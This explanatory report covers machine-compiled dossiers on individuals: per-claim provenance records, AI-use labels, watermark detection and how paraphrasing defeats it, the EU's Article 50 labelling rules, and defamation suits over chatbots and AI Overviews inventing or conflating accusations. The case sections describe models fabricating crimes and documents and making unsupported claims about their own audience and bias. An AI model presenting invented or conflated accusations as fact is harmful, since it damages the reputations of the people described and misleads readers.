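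It is sometimes hard to judge in advance how serious an error would be. A wrong date is usually trivial, but not if it puts Farrowby at the energy ministry during a scandal that began after she left. Conflating two people can also bring in a set of claims that each look harmless. The identity check should therefore cover every source, even those that support only minor claims. This takes less work than it sounds, because 30 claims may come from only a dozen pages.

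An office can also ask the model only for links and passages, which a researcher reads before writing the claims. The model then can't misreport a shared conference panel as a collaboration. Tools that only copy text from documents, such as the ACL-Verbatim system, go some way towards this. The researcher still has to reject pages about the dentist, and will never see a page that the search missed. But the researcher checks each source while writing, so nobody reads it twice and step 3 matters much less.

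The last option is to drop whatever nobody can check in the time available. AP's rule on doubtful material and Wikipedia's on contentious claims both amount to this. But little-known people and those the English-language press rarely covers have fewer sources, so strict deletion leaves them with the thinnest dossiers. A reader may also take an empty "publications" field to mean that Farrowby has written nothing. A note such as "Two titles found, neither confirmed" avoids misleading the reader. An unconfirmed accusation, however, should be left out entirely, without even a note.

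## Labels that show what a machine wrote and where a claim came from

Once an office has checked a dossier, its readers need some way to see what it checked. The usual word for this is provenance, but people use it for three different things:

| What people call provenance | Question it answers | What a reader learns about a quote |
|---|---|---|
| An AI-use label: a statement that a model produced or helped to produce a text | Did a model have a part in this document? | That a model may have handled it |
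| A technical mark: signed data inside a file, or a hidden pattern in the wording | Which system made this file or text, and when? | Which model may have handled it |
| A provenance record: a note attached to one claim | Where did this claim come from, and who checked it? | The original passage, its source and the checker's name |

Suppose a dossier quotes Farrowby as calling a carbon border tax "a tariff with better manners". A label at the top and a mark in the file would be accurate whether the model copied the sentence from the transcript or made it up. Human researchers misquote people too, and their documents would have neither the label nor the mark. Only the provenance record helps a reader judge the quote, because it contains the passage to compare it with.

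### A record for each claim

A usable record has to let a stranger repeat the checks without redoing the search. Here is one for the quote, with invented details:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | "A carbon border tax is a tariff with better manners," Farrowby told the committee in March 2024. |
| Source | Official transcript, 12 March 2024, page 14; copy saved in the office's files |
| Passage | "My own view is simple. A carbon border tax is a tariff with better manners. I would still introduce one." |
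| Why this is the right person | The witness list has "Odile Farrowby, Northmere Institute"; her staff page mentions the hearing |
| Who wrote the claim | A model found the transcript and drafted the line |
| Checked by | R. Hallam, 3 November 2026, against the transcript |
| Later statements | None found on border taxes as of 3 November 2026 |
| Subject's reply | Confirmed by email, 5 November 2026 |
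| Not checked | The recording of the hearing |

The passage field is the most useful. It includes the sentences on either side, so a reader can see in a few seconds that Farrowby was giving her own view and not summarising an opponent's. The saved copy matters because the web page that supported the claim in November may have changed or moved by spring.

The last row is easy to leave out, but without it the record looks more thorough than it is. Hallam compared the quote with a transcript, and official transcripts are often tidied. With that row included, a reader who needs the speaker's exact words knows to find the recording.

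A model can fill in this whole table, including the row with Hallam's name, but the office would then have to check the records as well as the claims, and an invented record would be worse than none. Software should therefore copy the passage directly from the saved page, and only the person who did the checking should be able to complete the "Checked by" row.

Writing thirty such records takes time, although checking the claims produces much of what goes into them. An office can reasonably keep full records for the claims that could do serious harm, and for the rest keep only the source, the passage and the word "unchecked". The record also has to stay with the claim. If somebody pastes the quote into a briefing without the table, readers can't see where it came from or whether anyone checked it, so the briefing needs at least a footnote pointing to the record.

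### Marks in files and in wording

One of the two kinds of technical mark is metadata, which is information stored in a file alongside its contents. Software can digitally sign metadata so that later tampering can be detected, and companies often call signed metadata content credentials. Under the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), which accompanies the EU's labelling rules, the metadata records whether an AI system generated or altered the content. The code also encourages companies to add the time and the names of the system and the company.

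Metadata has to be attached to a file, and the code acknowledges that free-form text can't carry any. If someone compiling a dossier copies a paragraph from a signed document into an email, the signature isn't copied with it. A label printed above the headline is also lost when somebody copies two sentences from page four. The code encourages organisations to work with their distributors to keep labels attached, and has AI companies forbid users from deliberately removing metadata. But a research assistant who pastes a paragraph into a briefing can lose the label without meaning to, and no one appears to have measured how often this happens.

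The second kind of mark, a watermark, survives copying because it is in the choice of words. In one well-known design, a program uses each word to sort the possible next words into two halves, and makes the model slightly more likely to choose from one of them. A person who knows nothing about the sorting will choose from that half about 50% of the time, so a detector counts how many of the text's words come from it, and a share well above 50% suggests that the model wrote the text.

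The count is weak evidence for a short text. A person has about a 2% chance of writing a 25-word quote in which 18 or more words happen to come from the favoured half. Among ten genuine quotes of that length, there is about a one in five chance that at least one will look machine-made. A person's chance of reaching the same share by luck in 200 words (144 favoured words) is below one in a billion.

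Rewriting also weakens a watermark. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) found that after people thoroughly paraphrased watermarked text, it took about 800 tokens on average to detect the watermark while keeping false alarms to one in 100,000. That is about 600 words, longer than almost any quote in a dossier.

Watermarks can't reliably distinguish genuine quotes from invented ones. A watermark makes a model favour certain words, which leaves a pattern in its text. A quote the model copies exactly should lack this pattern and one it invents should show it, but quotes are too short for the test. The test would also miss anything invented by a person or by a model without a watermark.

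Bontcheva and colleagues' code doesn't require watermarks in very short texts. It also lets companies restrict the detector for free-form text to verified experts, because its results may mislead. Research institutions and civil society organisations qualify for access, so Northmere could probably use the detector. Farrowby, a private individual who wanted to know whether a model had written a profile of her, might not be able to.

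### The duty to label under the EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires both kinds of disclosure in some cases. Providers, the companies that offer AI systems under their own name, must put machine-readable marks on what their systems generate. Deployers, the organisations that use the systems professionally (normally including those that compile dossiers), must disclose that a model generated or manipulated a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest.

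The duty to disclose doesn't apply if the text has had human review or editorial control and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) require somebody with relevant knowledge to examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check the facts. Correcting the grammar isn't enough, and neither is approval by a second AI system or a manager's quick glance. The publisher must also make the responsible party's identity and contact details easy to find.

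This is how the rule seems to apply to the texts that policy offices produce:

| Text | Label needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked profile of Farrowby on an institute's public website | Yes | Anyone can read it, and nobody has reviewed it |
| The same profile in a database open to any subscriber | Yes | Charging for access doesn't make a text private |
| Internal memo about her | No | The guidelines exclude texts that stay inside an organisation |
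| Consultant's dossier for one client | Almost certainly not | One client is a closed group |
| Published report with a machine-drafted profile that an expert has fact-checked | No, if the institute takes editorial responsibility | Both conditions of the exception hold |
| The same report after a model has rewritten parts of the approved text | Yes, unless somebody reviews the new version | Substantive changes by AI after approval cancel the exception |

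Offices will be unprepared for the last row, since asking a model to cut a finished report to two pages is routine. People could also dispute whether the published profile concerns a matter of public interest. The guidelines count politics, public administration and economic developments as such matters, which easily covers an account of Farrowby's views on subsidies. It is less clear whether a bare list of her jobs and email address would count.

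Most dossiers are internal, so Article 50 doesn't cover them. The duty on deployers also doesn't apply to a chatbot's news summary that only the user who asked for it can see. For the same reason, it probably wouldn't apply to a tool like Politico's Report Builder, which wrote a separate report for each subscriber's question, although the tool's provider would still have to mark the output.

The rule can apply to American institutes. It covers deployers outside the EU if they foresee that people there will read the text, and the European Commission treats posting on the open internet as one way of directing content to the EU. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the lower of the two applies, so an institute that qualifies and has a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €60,000.

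The duty to label published text has applied since 2 August 2026. According to COBALT, a law firm, an amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July and postponed several other deadlines in the Act. According to Ropes & Gray, another law firm, its only extension under Article 50 gave AI systems already on the market before 2 August until 2 December to start marking their output, and that date has also passed. An institute doesn't have to label texts it published before August, but a dossier that a model wrote in June and the institute published in September needed a label.

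The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means. In July the Commission approved their content but put off formal adoption until the translations were ready, according to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). The Commission's web page for them, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), now describes them as adopted and offers them in 23 languages.

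Independent experts wrote the voluntary code of practice, and organisations that sign it get a simpler way to show that they comply. According to the European Commission, about 190 had signed by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which signed the part on technical marks. The part on visible labels provides free icons that read "AI generated" or "AI modified", which signatories are to place where readers will see them at once, such as near the headline. An institute is allowed to label just the section that a model wrote.

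Signatories that rely on the exception for human review must have a policy and name whoever is responsible, but they don't have to document each review. So an institute can comply with the rules and still publish an unlabelled profile of Farrowby with no record of who checked it or what they checked. A reader who doubts one of the quotes can't tell from the missing label whether anyone checked it.

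Rules in a few other countries also cover text. China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require visible labels and hidden marks, and people who post machine-made content online must declare it. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, puts the duty on companies that offer generative AI and exempts people who only use their products. Neither country requires a source for individual claims.

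### What labels do to readers

In most of the experiments, a label made people a little more suspicious of a text. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed news headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. People who saw a headline labelled as AI-generated rated it less accurate and were less willing to share it. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline false, and it appeared for both true and false headlines, whether a person or a model had written them. Readers seem to have assumed "AI-generated" meant nobody had supervised the writing.

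*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found a similar drop in perceived accuracy among a nationally representative sample of 3,861 British adults who read an article about a proposed policy. The label also made them less interested in the policy but did not change their support for it. Making people more aware beforehand that AI can write text reduced the drop, so the effect may fade as labels become familiar.

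One large study found no significant drop in persuasion from labels. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read a machine-written argument about a public policy. Some were told that an AI model wrote it, some that a human expert did, and some saw no label. The arguments shifted views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly 95% of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how much people's views changed or how accurate they judged the message to be. Perhaps people judge an argument by its reasoning, but judge a headline by its source because it gives no reasoning. A dossier entry such as "sits on the advisory board of Tarnbeck Cells" gives no reasoning either, so it is more like a headline.

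A label that makes readers doubt every claim equally does little to help them use a dossier. Suppose that 27 of 30 claims are true, and that a label cuts the share a reader believes from 80% to 70%, for true and false claims alike. The reader would then believe 2.1 false claims on average instead of 2.4, but would also reject 2.7 more true ones. One in ten of the claims the reader believes would still be false. These percentages are invented, but Altay and Gilardi found a similar effect, with the label reducing belief in true headlines as well as false ones.

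The EU tested whether people in several member states noticed and understood its icons, and how far they trusted what they saw. Bontcheva and colleagues report that versions with a written word did better. These tests don't settle whether labels help people spot false claims, which is a different skill from noticing a label.

*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarises the experiment with material closest to a dossier, in which Jakesch and colleagues presented the same Airbnb host profiles as written by a person or by AI. People trusted the supposedly AI-written profiles less only when they thought they were seeing a mixture of both kinds. Staff may therefore stop reacting to the label if an office puts it on every dossier, but labelling only a few could unfairly make the subjects of those few look less trustworthy. People wrote all the profiles,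 so the experiment couldn't show whether labels help readers catch a model's errors.

Labels also affect the items that don't have them. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, asked people which news headlines they would share. When no headlines carried warnings, people said they would share 29.8% of the false ones. When some of the false headlines carried a warning, people said they would share 16.1% of those but 36.2% of the false ones without a warning, apparently because they took the missing warning as a sign that somebody had checked. Those warnings were about falsehood rather than AI, but *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a similar side effect with labels on AI-generated images, which made people more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled images and readier to believe false claims illustrated with human-made ones.

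No one appears to have tested whether a provenance record for each claim helps readers of a dossier judge its claims more accurately. It could help because readers can compare each claim with its source passage, but a busy reader may take a neat record as proof and never read the passage. Citations had that effect on people in Ding and colleagues' experiment.

### Whether a label passes the work to the reader

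There is a case for putting an AI-use label on every machine-compiled dossier even if the label doesn't make readers more accurate. The European Commission argues that people need to know where a text came from to make informed decisions. In policy work, a more practical reason is that models make unusual mistakes. A colleague who finds an odd quote in a dossier compiled by a careful human will assume a copying slip and look for the original. If the colleague knows that a model wrote the dossier, they will also consider that the original may not exist. A label takes almost no effort to add, and it warns the next person not to feed the text into another model as if it were a source.

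Critics can reply that the label lets the compiler skip fact-checking. Checking 30 claims at four minutes each takes two hours, and the compiler is best placed to do it because the sources are already open. If the compiler writes "AI-assisted, please verify" and sends the dossier to 20 colleagues, they might spend 40 hours between them repeating the same checks. Much more likely, each will assume that another will do it. Neither outcome helps the person profiled. Article 50 permits this, since a publisher who doesn't want to fact-check a profile can comply by labelling it. Rosenbaum disclosed his use of AI in his book's acknowledgments, but the book still contained 26 bad quotes.

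This objection is right about labels that mention only AI, but it isn't a reason for offices to drop them. An unchecked dossier is worse without a label than with one, and dropping the label gives the compiler no new reason to check. Labels should instead describe the checking as well as the machine's role. "A model drafted this profile. R. Hallam checked the quotes and board seats on 3 November 2026. Nobody has checked the publications" takes ten seconds to read and makes a named person responsible for specific checks. It also corrects the assumption that no human was involved, which Altay and Gilardi's readers apparently made.

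Even that statement belongs beside the claims, not only at the top. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* summarizes work by Pennycook in which unlabelled items gained credibility even after people had read an explanation of the labelling policy. Labelling both true and false items helped. When Pennycook and colleagues added "true" labels to some of the true headlines, people would have shared 26.9% of the unlabelled false headlines, down from 36.2%. A dossier that marks its checked claims should also mark the unchecked ones, in the same place and type size.

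## Defamation suits against the makers of AI systems

A label can warn readers that a claim may be false, but it doesn't protect the subject of a dossier if readers believe the claim anyway. If the claim damages her reputation, she can sue for defamation. The best-known suits so far are against the companies whose models generated the claims, though a person who repeats such claims in a dossier can be liable too.

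### What the subject has to prove

Suppose a chatbot tells a committee aide that Odile Farrowby took bribes from Tarnbeck Cells, the battery maker. To win damages in a US court, she would generally have to prove five things:

- Falsehood: she took no bribes, and the chatbot presented the bribes as fact.
- Defamatory meaning: the statement is about her and would make people think worse of her.
- Publication: somebody other than Farrowby received it. One reader is enough.
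- Fault: the company was careless or worse.
- Harm: she lost work, standing or peace of mind. Some states, including Delaware, presume harm from certain grave accusations, while others, including Tennessee, require proof.

Many errors in dossiers fail the second test. A wrong phone extension, an invented paper on border taxes or a false claim that Farrowby opposes nuclear subsidies misrepresents her, but probably wouldn't make people think worse of her. A dossier can therefore be full of misattributions and still give its subject no grounds to sue for defamation.

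How much fault a plaintiff must prove depends on who she is. A private person usually has to show negligence, meaning the company didn't take reasonable care. A public figure has to show actual malice, which means the company knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite the name, this doesn't require ill will. The public figure must also prove it with "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than the usual one in civil cases. The US Supreme Court introduced the actual malice rule for public officials in New York Times v. Sullivan (1964) and later extended it to other public figures. In the summer of 2026 it declined to hear a case that the lawyer Alan Dershowitz had hoped would overturn the rule, according to Techdirt.

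Many people in policy dossiers fall between public figures and private individuals. US courts can treat someone who has taken a prominent part in a public controversy as a public figure only for statements about that controversy. If Farrowby had campaigned for a carbon border tax, she might have to prove actual malice over a false claim about who paid for the campaign, but only negligence over a false claim about her divorce.

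Both standards are awkward to apply to a language model. Actual malice depends on what somebody knew, but nobody at the company reads an answer before the user does.

### The suits and where they stand

| Suit | What the system allegedly said | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI, Georgia | A lawsuit accused a radio host of embezzlement | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| Battle v. Microsoft, federal court in Maryland | An aerospace educator was a convicted terrorist | The court sent it to private arbitration in 2024 |
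| Starbuck v. Meta, Delaware | An activist took part in the US Capitol riot of 6 January 2021 | The two sides settled in August 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Google, Delaware | Women had accused the same activist of sexual assault, and he had a criminal record | The judge refused to dismiss it in July 2026 |
| Keene v. Google, federal court in Illinois | An author was serving a life sentence for murder | The judge let most of it proceed in September 2026, and Keene amended his complaint in October |
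| Wolf River Electric v. Google, Minnesota | The state's attorney general had sued a solar installer | It returned to state court in January 2026 |
| Two publishers v. Google, Munich | The publishers were known for scams | The court issued an injunction in May 2026, and Google said it would appeal |

No US court appears to have awarded damages against an AI company for a false statement its model made about someone. The only US court in the table to decide a case on the evidence ruled for the company. The Delaware and Illinois rulings only allow the claimants to gather evidence and try to prove their cases. The terms of Starbuck's settlement with Meta are not public, but Meta took him on as an adviser on political bias in its AI. Ashley MacIsaac's Canadian suit against Google ended without a ruling.

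Several of these suits arose because an AI system mixed up different people. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, confused Jeffery Battle, an educator, with Jeffrey Leon Battle, who had pleaded guilty to a plot to fight against American forces. Their names are almost identical, but checking any other detail would have distinguished them.

James Keene's case is harder because he and the man he was apparently confused with have different names. Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997 and received a ten-year sentence, then earned a pardon by going undercover in prison for the FBI to gather evidence against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. His memoir of this became the television series *Black Bird*. In May and June 2025, Google's AI Overviews allegedly described Keene as serving life without parole, in one case for murdering three women. The overviews cited a Wikipedia page that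 contained no such claims, according to the American magazine Reason. They had apparently attributed Hall's life sentence to Keene. Almost every page about either man mentions the other, so a system that confirms a page concerns Keene must still work out which man each sentence describes.

Wolf River Electric, a solar installer, and four of its officers sued over AI Overviews that described an attorney general's lawsuit against the company. Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models* reports their allegation that none of the linked sites mentioned any such suit. Minnesota's attorney general had sued several solar lenders in 2024, which may be where the story came from. Since Wolf River filed its suit, the parties have mostly disputed which court should hear it. Lambert's *Defamation in the AI Age*, a law firm's survey of early cases, describes the company's July 2025 motion to return the case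 from federal to state court. The case could be important because Walters, Keene and Starbuck are all public figures for the purposes of their suits, whereas Wolf River would need to prove only negligence if the court treats it as a private party.

### Why Mark Walters lost

In May 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host with no connection to the case, of embezzling the group's money. When Riehl asked to see the complaint, ChatGPT invented the full text, including a wrong case number, according to Walters's account in Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case*.

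Judge Tracie Cason granted summary judgment to OpenAI, ending the case before trial because the evidence left nothing for a jury to decide. She gave three reasons, each enough to defeat the claim.

Cason held that the output had no defamatory meaning because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have believed it without checking. Georgia's test is whether a reader could reasonably understand a statement as describing "actual facts" about the claimant, as Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up and that this version's training data ended before the lawsuit began. He established within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

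Cason found that OpenAI was not at fault under either the negligence or the actual malice standard. Walters's lawyer argued that a prudent person would not release a system that makes up false statements about people at random, according to the ABA Journal. Cason rejected this argument because it would make a developer liable for every mistake, however careful it was, which is strict liability, not negligence. Walters also offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently. On actual malice, OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing hallucinations, and Walters did not call an expert to rebut this.

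Walters admitted in sworn testimony before trial that he had suffered no harm, and he couldn't claim punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, argues that the case was so weak that other courts can learn little from it. It also identifies a problem with judging negligence by industry standards, since OpenAI is so large that it practically sets them. The Georgia ruling is a particularly poor guide to cases where the reader believed the claim and acted on it, as the organisers of MacIsaac's concert did.

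### Why the Delaware court let Starbuck continue

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, sued Google in October 2025 over 22 statements that he says its AI tools produced between August and October of that year. They included accusations of sexual assault, a conviction for assault and a shooting. Google doesn't contend that any of them is true. It asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that Starbuck hadn't shown publication, actual malice or harm.

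Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, rejected all three of Google's arguments. On harm, the judge found Starbuck's account of his fear of attack sufficient under either Delaware or Tennessee law. She did not decide whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google assumed for the purposes of its motion that it can.

Google relied heavily on the Walters ruling, but Judge Adams distinguished it for several reasons. The Georgia court ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, including Riehl's own account of what he believed. The Delaware court had only Starbuck's complaint and had to assume its factual allegations were true. Delaware law also doesn't require proof that the recipient believed the statement, so Riehl's disbelief might not have mattered there. On fault, Walters argued that OpenAI knew its model could hallucinate in general, whereas Starbuck alleges that Google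 deliberately built its AI to defame him and ignored his warnings about specific falsehoods.

Part of the ruling concerns publication, the requirement that someone other than the claimant saw the false statements. A claimant who only reads a chatbot's false answers to his own questions hasn't shown this. Starbuck said that two people had approached him about things Google's AI had told them. He also alleged that, according to the AI's own output, it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 unique users. Google objected that he wanted the court to trust the AI's output about its audience while rejecting its output about his life.

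Judge Adams credited the figure because, on a motion to dismiss, Delaware law requires only that a claim be possible, not probable. She thought it possible that the AI tracks who receives its answers, that it had counted correctly, and that Starbuck had not manipulated it into the admission. To reject the figure, she would have had to infer that the AI's answers on this point were never true, but judges must draw inferences in the claimant's favour at this stage. She then inferred that at least some of the 22 statements had reached some of those users.

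The number is very weak evidence, because a chatbot ordinarily has no access to other people's conversations and would probably make up a figure like this the same way it invents a birthday. Google's records should settle the question once the two sides exchange evidence. The allegation might not have got this far in federal court, where judges require a claim to be plausible, not just possible. Judge Adams treated another of the AI's supposed admissions the same way. It had allegedly told Starbuck that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. She called the theory sensational but declined to disregard it before seeing any evidence.

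### What a notice to the company changes

Starbuck's warnings are better evidence of actual malice than the AI's confessions. A public figure who sues an organisation must show that the particular people responsible for the publication knew it was false or were reckless about whether it was true. Before anybody complains, probably no one at Google knows what its AI generates about Starbuck. A written complaint can inform somebody, which makes any later repetition harder to excuse.

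He first complained publicly in December 2023, in a post on X that tagged Google's chief executive, and a Google employee then emailed him about it. In July and August 2025 he sent two letters, which Google's legal department received. The first statement in his suit dates from 14 August, two days after the second letter.

Google argued that the complaint doesn't describe the letters' contents, and that the letters reached its lawyers and not the engineers responsible for the output. Judge Adams answered that the letters might have listed the same falsehoods, and that the right people might have seen them and done nothing, though they could have fixed the problem. Starbuck will have to prove each of those steps. The letters came before every statement in the suit, so they could have listed the same falsehoods only if Google's AI was already producing them. Judge Adams also left open the possibility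 that Google's legal department includes the people responsible for policing its AI.

Even if Starbuck proves all of this, it is hard to decide whether Google was at fault. A newspaper that reprints a story after learning that it is false has knowingly published a falsehood. A model writes a new answer each time, perhaps with a different false accusation, so the company might know that the last answer was wrong without knowing whether the next one will be. The Georgia court held that a company isn't at fault merely because it knows its model makes mistakes. Starbuck's claim is narrower, since he alleges that Google knew its AI kept making things up about him in particular. If a jury finds that Google was reckless to keep answering questions about him after such warnings, companies would have a strong reason to block or check answers about anyone who complains.

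Keene's suit raises the same issue with a clearer record. He complained three times in May and June 2025, and Google allegedly apologised each time and blamed an error by its AI. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that his amended complaint, filed on 14 October, lists further overviews from June to September 2026. One allegedly repeated the life sentence almost a year after his last complaint. Others are weaker grounds for a suit, such as the description of him as a "former drug-dealing kingpin", because he did plead guilty to a drug conspiracy. He denies that he was a kingpin or dealt in guns. The complaint asks for at least $2.5 million on its first page and what looks like $250 million further on. Google had not responded by mid-October.

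The subject of a private dossier is in a much worse position to complain. Starbuck and Keene could type their own names into Google's products and read the results. Farrowby can't warn a company about a false claim in a file that she doesn't know exists, and her own search might not reproduce the claim.

### The disclaimer defence

AI companies commonly answer these suits by pointing to their warnings. The argument has four steps:

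1. The company warns users that the output may be wrong.
2. A reasonable reader who has seen the warning doesn't take the output as a statement of fact.
3. Only words that a reasonable reader would take as a statement of fact can defame somebody.
4. So the output can't defame anybody.

Step 3 is ordinary defamation law, so the courts have concentrated on the first two.

| Court | Did the company warn users? | Would a reasonable reader take the output as fact? |
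|---|---|---|
| Georgia (Walters) | Yes, repeatedly | Not a reader in Riehl's position |
| Delaware (Starbuck) | Not yet established | Left until there is evidence |
| Illinois (Keene) | Disputed | An ordinary Google user could |
| Munich | The overview itself contained no warning | Yes, because readers had no reason to check |

In the Georgia case, OpenAI told the court that a line directly below the text box read, "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts." Riehl had also accepted terms of use that made him responsible for verifying the output, and ChatGPT had responded during the conversation that it couldn't open the document.

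Google tried the same defence in Delaware, but its warnings were not in Starbuck's complaint, so Judge Adams declined to assume what they said or who had seen them. Google also argued that the warnings ruled out actual malice, since a company that admits its tool makes mistakes isn't trying to deceive anyone. She noted that Google had cited no case on whether a warning protects a company accused of deliberate defamation.

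In Illinois, Keene's lawyer said test searches had produced overviews that carried no warning. The judge, Thomas Durkin, therefore set step 1 aside, but he also rejected much of step 2. Riehl had deliberately asked a chatbot to produce a document and received many signs that it was false, whereas a person who types "Jimmy Keene net worth" into Google wants a fact, and many people would have no reason to doubt the answer. Google argued that users could follow the link to Wikipedia and discover the error. Durkin thought the link made things worse, because a citation suggests that the overview summarises verifiable facts and that no more research is needed.

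The Munich court reached a similar conclusion from German press law, which protects people who read only a newspaper's front page. If a headline makes sense on its own, the publisher is liable for it even if the article corrects it. The court treated the overview like a headline. It added that overviews would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for them if everybody knew they were unreliable and users had to open every link. Opening the links might not help much. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis by the startup Oumi in which the linked sources did not support 56% of the overviews' correct answers.

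The disclaimer defence also seems too broad. A newspaper couldn't escape liability by printing "some of these stories may be false" on every page, because the warning doesn't tell readers which stories to doubt. Companies can reply that readers know chatbots are less reliable than newspapers and adjust for it. That reply works for Riehl, but Ding and colleagues found that citations make readers more trusting. A research tool that attaches a link to each line about Farrowby is much more like the overviews about Keene than the fake complaint about Walters.

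When a compiler copies text out of a chatbot, the warning is left behind, as a label would be. OpenAI's terms addressed this by requiring Riehl to "take ultimate responsibility for the content being published".

### Section 230 and whose words they are

Section 230 is a 1996 US law that protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider", meaning anyone else who helps create or develop the information. Farrowby can sue a person who posts a lie about her on Facebook, but she can't sue Facebook for it. Whether the law protects an AI company depends on whether the company helped create or develop the information in its model's answer.

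The argument for protecting AI companies from these suits is that a model only recombines what other people wrote. US courts have already protected automated text of this kind. In O'Kroley v. Fastcase (2016), a man sued Google because a search result showed his name beside words about indecency with a child, which came from a different case in the same legal document. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google, even though Google's software had put the two fragments together. A company could argue that Keene's overview is the same kind of accident, written more fluently. Google still describes its overviews this way, telling The Decoder that they are designed to "reflect the information that exists on the web".

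The argument against Section 230 protection is that the model writes sentences nobody else has written. The search result about O'Kroley showed fragments copied from a real document, with gaps a careful reader could notice, whereas the overviews about Keene stated outright that he was serving a life sentence. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the legislators who wrote Section 230, have said that it doesn't cover generative AI. In Walters, a technology law clinic at New York University filed a brief supporting neither side, which Law360 described in its headline as a warning against immunity.

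US courts usually ask whether the company materially contributed to whatever makes the content unlawful. On that test, the answer probably depends on the type of error:

- If a model accurately repeats a newspaper's false claim that Farrowby took bribes, the falsehood is the newspaper's, and Section 230 may well protect the model's maker.
- If the model invents the bribes, nobody else provided the information, so the protection looks very weak.
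- If the model gives Farrowby a bribery conviction that belongs to the dentist, every fact comes from somebody else's page, but the false link between them is the model's.

Conflation is therefore the hardest question under Section 230, and several of the suits involve it. The company probably isn't protected, since the link is the only false part of the statement. O'Kroley is the strongest authority for the opposite view. No US court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers defamation by generative AI. The Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without relying on it, and Google didn't raise it in any of its three arguments in Starbuck's case.

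The Munich court has answered the equivalent question under European law. In LG München I (2026), two related publishers complained about overviews that appeared when someone searched for the name of their online shop with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested adding. The overviews began with "Yes" and linked the publishers to companies that trap customers in subscriptions. The first source they cited was a law firm's article that didn't mention the publishers.

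German courts had previously held search engines liable only after somebody reported an obvious violation, because a search engine merely points to other people's pages. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026), the Munich court declined to extend this rule to AI Overviews because they had their own wording and structure and contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. The court also reasoned that if Google weren't responsible, the publishers would have nobody to sue, since the owners of the linked pages had never made the claims. For the same reasons, it held that Google couldn't use the protection that the EU's Digital Services Act gives to companies that host other people's content.

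The publishers had an easier task than an American claimant would, because German law doesn't require proof of fault for an order to stop repeating a false statement, and Google had to prove that the most damaging factual claims were true. The court noted that Google could have checked the overview against the overview's own sources, which amounts to an automated support check. If an American court accepted such a check as part of reasonable care, a private claimant such as Wolf River would have the evidence of negligence that Walters lacked.

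The Munich order is an interim injunction that threatens Google with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach but gives the publishers no compensation. The publishers also lost on two points, including a statement that they worked with a debt collector, which the court didn't consider damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google. Google told Xpert.Digital that it intended to appeal (*When AI commits character assassination*, 2026), but no decision on an appeal appears to have followed. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted that a false overview could be unlawful but dismissed the case because the overview was not false.

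## When the researcher who compiles or circulates a dossier is liable

The subject of a dossier who can't win against an AI company may still have a claim against the person who repeated its model's output. Suppose an analyst at a think tank uses a model that generates a sentence claiming the Northmere Institute disciplined Odile Farrowby in 2023 for hiding payments from Tarnbeck Cells. Neither the payments nor the discipline happened. If the analyst puts the sentence in a dossier and sends it to a colleague, Farrowby may be able to sue the analyst.

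### Repeating a claim publishes it again

The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American common law that Yale Law Tech (2021) excerpts, treats anyone who repeats a defamatory statement as if they had made it first. Crediting the source rarely helps. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Is Accurately Repeating a Defamatory Allegation Itself Defamatory?*, a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, gives the example of a writer who reports that Teresa alleges Paul committed armed robbery. Teresa did allege it, but if Paul is innocent, he can often sue the writer too. A researcher who writes "According to ChatGPT, Northmere disciplined Farrowby" is unlikely to be any safer.

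Virginia Defamation Lawyer's *Republication By Spreading Rumors or Reporting What Others Have Said* puts the rule less strictly and argues that liability depends largely on whether the person repeating a statement adopts it as their own. Most dossiers adopt their claims by listing them as facts.

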